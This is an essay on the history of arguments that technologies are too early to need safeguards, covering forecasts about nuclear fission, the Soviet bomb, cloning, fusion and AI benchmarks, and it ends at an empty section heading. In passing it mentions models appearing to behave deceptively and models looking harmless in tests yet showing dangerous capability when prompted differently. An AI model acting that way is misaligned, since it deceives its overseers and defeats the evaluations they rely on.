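# The track record of arguments that a technology is too early to need safeguards

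## What the "too early" argument claims and how its record can be judged

The "too early" argument is that safeguards on a technology should wait because the stage that would need them has not arrived. A safeguard is a rule, technical protection or safety practice meant to prevent or limit harm from a technology. A stage is a level of capability at which people expect the technology to become dangerous enough to need new safeguards. People can make this argument without opposing safeguards in general, because their objection is to the timing.

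Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the "too early" argument plainly in an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, which Today in the Markets reposted. He said that regulating the leading AI models of the day would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet airliner. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could match even a cat at learning. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* reports that he also argued early rules would stifle competition.

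Governments face the same question of timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and produced with the help of more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

### Five claims in one argument

Anyone who wants to defend waiting has to defend some combination of five claims:

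1. The stage is far off.
2. People will recognise the stage when it arrives.
3. They will be able to build safeguards in time after that.
4. Someone with the power to act will act.
5. Safeguards made now would be costly or wrong.

LeCun made three of these claims. He said that several "conceptual breakthroughs" still separated AI from human-level intelligence, that people could control such systems by building "moral character" into them, and that rules made in 2023 would do damage. The comparison with jets also depends on the other two claims, because waiting for the airliner is safe only if people recognize it when it arrives and somebody then writes the rules.

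Recognising a stage requires a threshold, a stated test or description meant to show that the stage has arrived. LeCun's cat is a loose threshold because cats learn many things and he did not specify which of them count. Some stages are blurred, meaning that nobody can date their arrival or agree on it, because capability grew gradually or took a form that the definition missed. Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* how this happens with weakly defined technologies. A single name such as "nanotechnology" or "artificial intelligence" covers many different activities, and lawmakers who draw a fixed line around the name may find that research has moved past it. Parson gives the attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research as examples.

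Whether safeguards can be built in time depends on the lead time and the warning gap. Lead time is the time needed to design, build and put in place a safeguard once someone has decided to. The warning gap is the time between the first usable sign that a stage is arriving and the first serious harm it makes possible. Safeguards come in time only if the lead time, plus the time people spend deciding, fits inside the warning gap. Technologies once spread so slowly that this was easy. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* notes that the spindle of the first Industrial Revolution took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave regulators a "time buffer". The paper doubts that AI will leave a similar buffer, even though it is sceptical of acting on distant fears about AI.

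The first four claims all concern the danger of waiting. If a stage is fifty years off, a year's delay does little harm even if the other three claims are false, though people will still have to stop waiting at some point. When the stage is close, waiting is safe only if people recognise it, have time to build safeguards and then act. If each of these conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent. Independence is a simplification, since a clear threshold probably makes action more likely, which would raise the figure.

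One argument for waiting is that safeguards made now would be burdensome or wrong, and real cases support it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001. He also cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. His counterexample is social media, where governments are struggling with harms after two decades of inaction.

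So one failed claim does not settle the matter. If experts misjudged when the danger would arrive, waiting was riskier than it looked, but a critic still has to show that some safeguard was available and worth adopting. Similarly, a defender can point to a foolish early rule as evidence that waiting had a benefit in that case, but not as evidence of how far off the danger was.

### Collingridge's dilemma

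The best-known account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology's harms, people must know what the harms will be and be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it, but they know too little to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, Collingridge writes, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

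Collingridge's example was the car. In Croy's retelling (*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996), designers and lawmakers could easily have changed the car in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Everyone can now see the effects, and the car is hard to change because so much else has come to depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Entrenchment is also political because, as Parson points out, a technology in wide use gains constituencies that want it to continue.

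This dilemma partly supports the "too early" argument, since safeguards designed before anyone knows the harms will often address the wrong problems. But it also weakens the argument, because if control gets harder with time, safeguards may be slow to build later, and there may be no one willing to impose them.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists two ways out of the dilemma, which are to keep regulation flexible enough to follow what people learn or to try to predict possible futures as early as possible. Collingridge thought prediction was doomed for a new technology and focused on flexibility, by which he meant keeping decisions correctable, though he admitted that this is expensive. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and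 when fixing it costs little. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, and distrusting projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending or specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these last features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

When applied to timing, the remedy is to choose whichever option would be easier to correct if it proved wrong, whether that means acting early or waiting. A rule that officials must review after two years is fairly easy to correct. A decision to wait is also fairly easy to correct while a technology is still small, but it becomes very hard to correct once millions of people rely on the product.

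Croy mainly objects that nobody can follow the advice without some of the foresight that Collingridge rules out. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, so nobody could have worked out how much correctability to pay for. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy also argues that some technologies are easier to predict than others, since people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908, and that Collingridge gave no guidance on which technologies count as new. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) adds that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which is a serious omission in an argument about what is too early.

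Parson bases his criticism on a review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, in which he found the tension between knowledge and control to be real but much less disabling than the dilemma suggests. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes, and regulators who understand a pollutant can act on it whatever machine emits it. They did eventually control car emissions, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Progress was slower and more contentious where the mechanism of harm was new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, which were then in wide use, destroy ozone in the stratosphere.

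Parson counts catching up late as success only if the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. If he is right, newness alone is a poor guide to whether waiting is dangerous. It is more useful to ask whether people already understand how the harm would come about and whether they could reverse it.

### Never, until a date, or until a stage

Arguments about timing often conflate three positions. One is that a technology should never have safeguards. No later event will prompt someone who believes this to review whether safeguards are needed.

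Deferring safeguards to a fixed date, unlike deferring them to a stage of development, doesn't require anyone to recognise when the technology has reached that stage. A law set to take effect in 2030 will do so even if nobody is monitoring the technology. But the date is fixed regardless of the technology's capability, so the safeguards will come too late if progress is fast and serve no purpose if it stalls.

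The "too early" argument usually defers safeguards until the technology reaches a certain stage. The attraction is that the timing depends on how the technology develops. But this works only if somebody can tell when that stage has come. If nobody has stated a threshold, safeguards can be put off forever, because each new capability can be said to fall short of it.

A stage-gated plan is meant to prevent that slide. It requires stronger safeguards only once a technology reaches a threshold stated in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the general form for AI: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer must delay if they are not. Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious actor through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company could deploy such a model only where a determined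 user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Because tests are imperfect, Karnofsky suggests requiring the protections when a model comes near the capability, before it clearly has it. Several AI companies have published policies of this kind since 2023.

People who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same plan, and Karnofsky counts this as one of its main benefits. Because the plan does not assume the capability is far off, it depends all the more on people recognizing the capability, having time to build safeguards, and acting. Karnofsky acknowledges that a model may look harmless in tests and then show the capability when prompted differently. He also wrote that nobody knew how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything,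 and that nobody could promise a solution by any given time. His answer is that the developer stops until the protections are ready. That is reasonable, but it means that if the safeguards are late, safety depends entirely on someone's willingness to stop.

### What counts as success or failure

Judging a past case requires knowing when people decided to wait, what stage they were waiting for, and what safeguard they could have adopted instead. The argument failed if serious harm came before safeguards did, and if a safeguard available earlier would probably have prevented much of that harm without drawbacks as large as the harm. It succeeded if waiting led to no serious harm, or if the early safeguard's drawbacks would have outweighed its benefits. Harm that no available safeguard could have prevented does not count against waiting. A case is undecided if the evidence does not show whether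 the safeguard's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks.

The five claims need to be judged separately. The argument can succeed even when a stage arrives decades ahead of the forecasts, if people notice and act quickly. It can also fail after an accurate forecast because nobody acted.

Luck is one of two things that can distort the verdict. Parson warns that a low death toll does not prove that the risk of a rare catastrophe was managed well, since a few decades may be too short a time to tell. His examples are the early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the particle colliders that some experts feared might destroy the Earth. In both cases experts assessed the risks, the research went ahead and no disaster followed. Either careful management or luck could explain that outcome, so for dangers of this sort the absence of disaster is only weak evidence that waiting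 was safe.

The other is a threshold that moves. People who said that safeguards could wait for some capability may decide, once it arrives, that it was never the important one. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking what commitment people would have written several years ago and holding them to it now. Its imagined commitment from 2020 would have halted AI development once a model appeared to behave deceptively, which the post says has since happened. The check is useful, but someone who already knows what happened can invent a past threshold that suits their argument, so documents from the time are much better evidence.

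How things turned out doesn't settle whether it was reasonable to wait. Suppose experts give a stage a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years, so officials plan on its not arriving, and it arrives in the eighth year. The planning forecast was wrong. But if a safeguard would have cost $5 million and prevented $30 million in harm, the expected loss from waiting was 10 percent of $30 million, or $3 million. That is less than the cost of the safeguard, so waiting was the better bet given what people knew. If the harm were $100 million instead, the expected loss would be $10 million, and waiting would be a mistake even if the stage never arrived.

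This defence applies only to people who used the evidence they had or could easily have obtained. Parson cites work by Donald Ludwig and colleagues on fisheries, where political pressure pushes officials to resolve uncertainty optimistically, and overfishing follows despite laws against it. Forecasts about dangerous technologies may come under similar pressure. One stage arriving earlier than forecast can be bad luck, but if stages keep arriving early, the forecasts are probably biased, and people who rely on the next one without correcting for that have a much weaker excuse.

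## Whether dangerous stages arrived sooner than experts expected

Arguments for waiting usually begin with a forecast that the dangerous stage is far off. There is a detailed record of such forecasts in nuclear physics. Physicists argued for forty years about whether anyone could release the energy in atoms, and generals, scientists and diplomats then argued about how soon a second country would do it.

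### The chain reaction

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence. The year before, two members of his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, by a figure Rutherford gave later, so the machine used far more energy than it yielded.

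*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the debate from the discovery of radioactivity onwards. Many eminent colleagues shared Rutherford's view. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Einstein thought efforts to release atomic energy were fruitless, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, disagreed and called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Rutherford was less certain than his famous remark suggests. Around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons would open new possibilities if somebody found a way to make them using little energy.

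Few of these forecasts had dates, which makes them hard to score. But in 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that people would travel to the Moon before they could use atomic energy. The first atomic bomb came 24 years before the first Moon landing.

The physicists went wrong because they were all thinking about known processes and disagreed only about whether those could be made more efficient. None of them foresaw that a heavy nucleus might break into two large pieces, as Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's experiments on uranium in Berlin revealed in December 1938. Rutherford's remark was true of the methods he had in 1933, but his listeners could infer very little from it about what would be possible in 1939.

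Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, took the remark as a challenge. He realised that if a neutron striking a nucleus released two more neutrons, those could strike other nuclei, and the process would sustain itself. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late to take any action", a passage Weart quotes from Szilard's papers in *Scientists with a secret*.

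British physicists were unimpressed with good reason, because none of the reactions Szilard had in mind would work. Even he, the person most worried about this stage, lost confidence in it. He tried beryllium and then indium, and in the last days of 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he read about fission, which put the stage within reach, and cabled London to ignore his letter.

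### The secrecy campaign of 1939

Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, were both in New York by then. When Szilard asked him to keep fission research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought it unlikely that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later said that they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

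By mid-March 1939, Fermi's and Szilard's experiments had shown that each fission releases about two neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's circle then drew up a fairly practical scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Bohr, two leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* all agreed to take part.

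The scheme needed Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing the same experiments, and he refused. Weart finds several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he feared that others would publish first and that his group would then lose funding for work on nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees with no official standing. He had also seen a news report that seemed to show the Americans had already published the key result, but it described a different, harmless kind of neutron. Finally, his group thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb they imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium, but they had not considered separating out the rare isotope uranium-235, and plutonium had not been discovered.

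On 22 April, French physicists published a paper estimating that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Within a week, German officials had met and decided to secure all the uranium in the country, and two chemists in Hamburg had written to the German War Office about explosives. The same paper prompted British physicists to alert their government.

Secrecy came about a year later. During 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed the way to plutonium. At his university's request, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. By the summer the physicist Gregory Breit had a committee screening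 American papers on fission, which he set up in a few weeks once the fall of France had changed people's minds.

It is uncertain how much Szilard's efforts achieved. Katja Grace studied him as a possible example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published her study, summarised her findings in *New report* (2015). She judged that several of his predictions were right and that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. But that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons, so the slowing may have made little difference. Szilard's patent did not keep the idea secret or alert the military. His and Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of American work. *The Nuclear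 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) compares Grace's mixed verdict with a more sceptical one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who stresses how thoroughly Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

The atomic bomb arrived sooner than most nuclear physicists expected. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 generally assumed that if anyone built such a weapon, it would be the next generation. In April 1939 Bohr argued that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, because it "would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms would be enough. The United States then spent about two billion dollars on building the bomb. Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less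 than seven years after the discovery of fission.

The forecast was badly wrong, and people used it to delay a safeguard that was ready to try. It is much less clear that the delay did serious harm, because Germany never built a bomb and Szilard's scheme was not designed to stop the Americans from building one.

### The Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima everybody knew that a bomb was possible. The Americans knew exactly how to make one, and they had only one likely rival to assess. Predicting when that rival would have a bomb should have been easier than Rutherford's forecast, but most of the estimates were still too long. Historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of them, which range from two years to never. The table gives some of the main ones, with the dates they imply.

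| Forecaster | When | Estimate for a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | 1944 | Three or four years | 1947–1948 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in secret | 1960–1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
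| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Less than a year earlier, the CIA had estimated that the earliest possible date for a test was about ten months later than that. Bush and Conant came closest to giving a useful warning, although their estimate was a year or two too short if they were counting from 1944.

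Groves knew as much as anyone about building a bomb, but he made one of the largest errors in predicting how long a rival would take to build one. He gave three different ranges in three months. The 20-year figure that people remember is the top of the last one, which he gave to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). He pointed out that the plutonium works at Hanford had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, and he thought at least half of their products needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry over 18 months to acquire. In his view, a rival could build a bomb in five to seven years only with open help from the United States, England and Switzerland. When the chairman asked whether all this was a guess, Groves agreed and added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

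Groves was also confident because he knew secretly that the Americans and British had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, since uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves wrongly assumed an economy under normal conditions. Stalin could divert resources from civilian needs, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia. He also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which Groves seems to have left out of his calculation even though he knew more about them than other forecasters did. The physicists who predicted five or six years were closer partly by luck, because they gave little weight to industrial obstacles that Stalin then overcame by force.

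The estimates were also vague. "Five years" could mean the time to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile of weapons. Many people gave the same number for different reasons, which made it look more reliable than it was. Some repeated "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the expected date kept moving later.

These estimates mattered because officials were deciding whether to seek international control of the bomb. In 1944 Bush and Conant cited their estimate of three or four years when they argued for sharing scientific information under an international body with the right to inspect every laboratory and factory. Groves estimated twenty years and believed the bomb would give the United States a lasting advantage, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. In June 1945 a committee of senior officials recommended staying ahead while also seeking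 agreements. It put the American lead in production at three to ten years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Later that year James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, made a clear "too early" argument at a meeting recorded in the State Department records. He said that he was closest to Groves's views and that too little was yet known to discuss international cooperation.

Some officials who allowed that a Soviet bomb might be twenty years away still argued against waiting. In September 1945, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that it mattered much less whether the Russians needed four years or twenty than whether they were willing partners when they succeeded. Stimson (1945) warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust and speed up their work.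 His deputy, Robert Patterson, used the same range to argue for acting at once. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he reasoned that the American monopoly could not last more than twenty years, so the government should try to prevent an arms race while it was still ahead.

The failure of international control is therefore hard to blame on Groves's forecast. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. The studies that Hatz reviews attribute its failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. Groves's long estimate gave people who already preferred delay another argument for it. A more accurate estimate would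 have removed that argument, but probably not the Soviet objections.

### Mammal cloning

Biologists made a similar mistake about cloning. In 1984 James McGrath and Davor Solter reported moving nuclei from mouse embryos into fertilised eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. Nuclei from all but the earliest embryos failed to support development, and the two concluded that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible". Two years later Steen Willadsen cloned sheep from embryo cells. In July 1996 Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues in Scotland produced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a cell of an adult ewe.

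Like Rutherford, McGrath and Solter had included an important qualification: they wrote about *simple* transfer, in a species that turned out to be difficult. The Scottish team first starved the donor cells so that they stopped dividing, which synchronized them with the egg. The 1984 result was sound evidence about one method, but it misled people who read it as a limit on all methods.

Dolly was born in 1996, only twelve years after experts had called cloning a mammal impossible. The public learned about her in February 1997, and governments hurried to respond. President Clinton gave his bioethics commission ninety days to report on human cloning and barred federal money for it in the meantime. We can't say that the 1984 paper led governments to put off a law, since few were considering one. Officials had to improvise once the news was out, but they had plenty of time. Scientists did not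 clone a monkey by Dolly's method until late 2017, and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, which was the outcome people feared most.

### Stages that came late or never

Fusion power is the best-known example of a technology that has taken longer than experts predicted. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, no commercial fusion plant supplies electricity. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid. Detailed safety rules for fusion power stations written in 1955 would have had nothing to apply to for decades and would probably have described the wrong machines.

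The fusion bomb, on the other hand, came quickly, and the United States tested one in 1952. A weapon has to release its energy only once, whereas a power station has to contain the reaction, keep it going and pay for itself. A forecast can therefore be far too optimistic about a useful product even when a dangerous use of the same physics arrives early.

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine in the forty years since the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book described machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and warned that they might spread out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that such machines could not work as described, and Drexler wrote in 2004 that manufacturing at this scale would not need self-replicating machines. People who said in 1986 that binding rules could wait have been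 right so far.

Warnings of disaster have a poor record too. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* lists several, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate of three-to-one odds that humanity would not survive the century and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s. These are fair examples of overconfidence, but a forecast of harm can fail even when the dangerous capability is real. The weapons Russell feared already existed. He misjudged how governments would behave, so his error is weak evidence about how well experts predict when a technology will arrive.

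### What larger studies of forecasts found

Famous cases are a biased sample. People remember Rutherford because he was strikingly wrong, and they have forgotten hundreds of duller predictions. Studies that score many forecasts together give a better idea of whether technologies usually arrive sooner or later than experts expect.

Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) compared published technology forecasts with what later happened. They found that forecasters were about as likely to overestimate the time a technology would take as to underestimate it. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Carie Mullins co-wrote this study and also produced retrospective reviews of forecasting, so the study and her reviews are not wholly separate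 evidence.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high but found a marked difference between technologies for handling information and those meant to have physical effects. This record is better than the nuclear cases would suggest, and it counts against the idea that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Intelligence agencies have also had successes, and Gordin notes that the Americans announced China's first nuclear test in 1964 a few weeks before it happened.

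However, studies of this kind can assess only forecasts that somebody made, so they leave out technologies that nobody predicted, such as fission. They therefore probably undercount the kind of surprise that matters most for safeguards.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, looked for such surprises in a different way. It searched nearly forty measures of technological progress, such as the speed of travel and the power of explosives, for sudden jumps above the earlier trend. It found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which delivered thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power for a given weight. The group had looked for measures where people suspected a jump, so ten in forty overstates how common large jumps are. A jump above trend may also not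 surprise the people working on it. By 1944 the scientists designing the Manhattan Project's bombs at Los Alamos fully expected a jump in explosive power.

Dangerous stages therefore seem to arrive sooner than experts expect often, but not as a rule. Fye's evidence suggests that forecasts are too early about as often as they are too late, and fusion and nanomachines show that a predicted stage can fail to appear for a long time. Someone who assumes that every dangerous technology will arrive sooner than experts say will often be wrong.

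Safeguards timed to an expert forecast can easily be late, even if the forecast is unbiased. Suppose experts expect a stage in twenty years and are as likely to be too early as too late. A government that plans to have its safeguards ready in that year will be late about half the time. If it wants no more than a 10 percent chance of being late, it has to be ready much earlier, perhaps in only five or six years. Groves's three ranges in 1945 for the first Soviet atomic bomb ran from 5 to 20 years. The shortest estimate was wrong by little more than a year, but the officials who found his forecast reassuring were relying on the longest.

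## How forecasts of AI abilities compared with events

AI forecasts are easier to score than the physicists' were because several groups have collected dated, numerical predictions since 2021 and published the results. The best-known statements that AI was too far off to worry about were much vaguer than these predictions.

### Distance as a reason to wait

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he said in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had recently warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng answered in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" to that from the technology he was building.

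He did think AI would do harm. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he repeated the comparison while warning about lost jobs. A year later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said that sentient AI might take "hundreds or thousands of years" and that talk of evil AI was distracting from unemployment.

Andrew Ng's comparison of worries about unfriendly AI (UFAI) to worries about overpopulation on Mars assumes that the danger is far off and that there will be plenty of warning before it arrives. Before Mars could be overpopulated, people would have to land there, settle and have many children, and everyone would see each step coming. Ng did not say what the equivalent steps were for AI. According to a commenter on the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, Yann LeCun held a milder view at the time. He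 agreed that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, but thought that until then people should talk about them and not act.

In October 2016, the technology committee of the US National Science and Technology Council judged in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its main reason, in the longer passage quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), was that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already caused, and fund long-term research. The committee agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, but it relied less on this than Ng did. It also wanted officials to track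 AI milestones.

The argument that a technology is too early to need safeguards can hold even if its forecast is wrong, but only if no safeguard against the later danger needs an early start. Within weeks of the White House report, Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that it had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and said the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison.

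### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system scored 6.9 percent at the time, and the forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3 percent. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even their 2025 figure surprisingly high.

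The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. Google's researchers published the top result, from their Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7 percent, and the forecasts would have been slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, predicting 57 percent when the result was about 68. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 percent by then. Progress was a little slower than predicted on one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can resist deliberately altered pictures.

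The next round of forecasts was more accurate. By June 2023 the MATH score was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had registered a year before (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU again fell well short. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tested Metaculus's forecasts of AI progress and found no overall bias towards predicting faster or slower progress. People can evidently forecast benchmark scores reasonably well when they practise and have recent data.

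Forecasts made further ahead did worse. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons and "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030, but AI systems did it in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8 percent in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

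Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal does not show a sudden advance in July 2025. The five problems that the AI systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond them. The medal still came years before most of the tournament's forecasters expected it.

AI also solved a harder mathematical problem sooner than forecasters expected. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts on its LEAP panel whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median estimates as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium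 Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters still had a median date of December 2035 in June 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the remaining six, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

The experts' forecast for 2027 may still turn out to be technically correct, because the question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave a 2 percent chance for 2027 because of this rule, but 40 percent for 2030.

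Many of the experts who gave low probabilities wrote that these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" which current AI could not make. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI work relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the experts were partly right about where the ideas came from, but wrong that AI could not get from there to a solution.

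Forecasts from large surveys of AI researchers cannot be scored yet, but they have changed a lot. In 2022 about 740 researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that could outperform humans at every task, almost the same as in a similar survey in 2016. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues put the question to 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the median was 2047. The date moved thirteen years in one year, the year in which ChatGPT appeared, so it was never a firm basis for policy. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116. Most of the people invited also did not answer. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives response rates of 21 percent for 2016 and 17 percent for 2022.

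### Forecasts that were too fast

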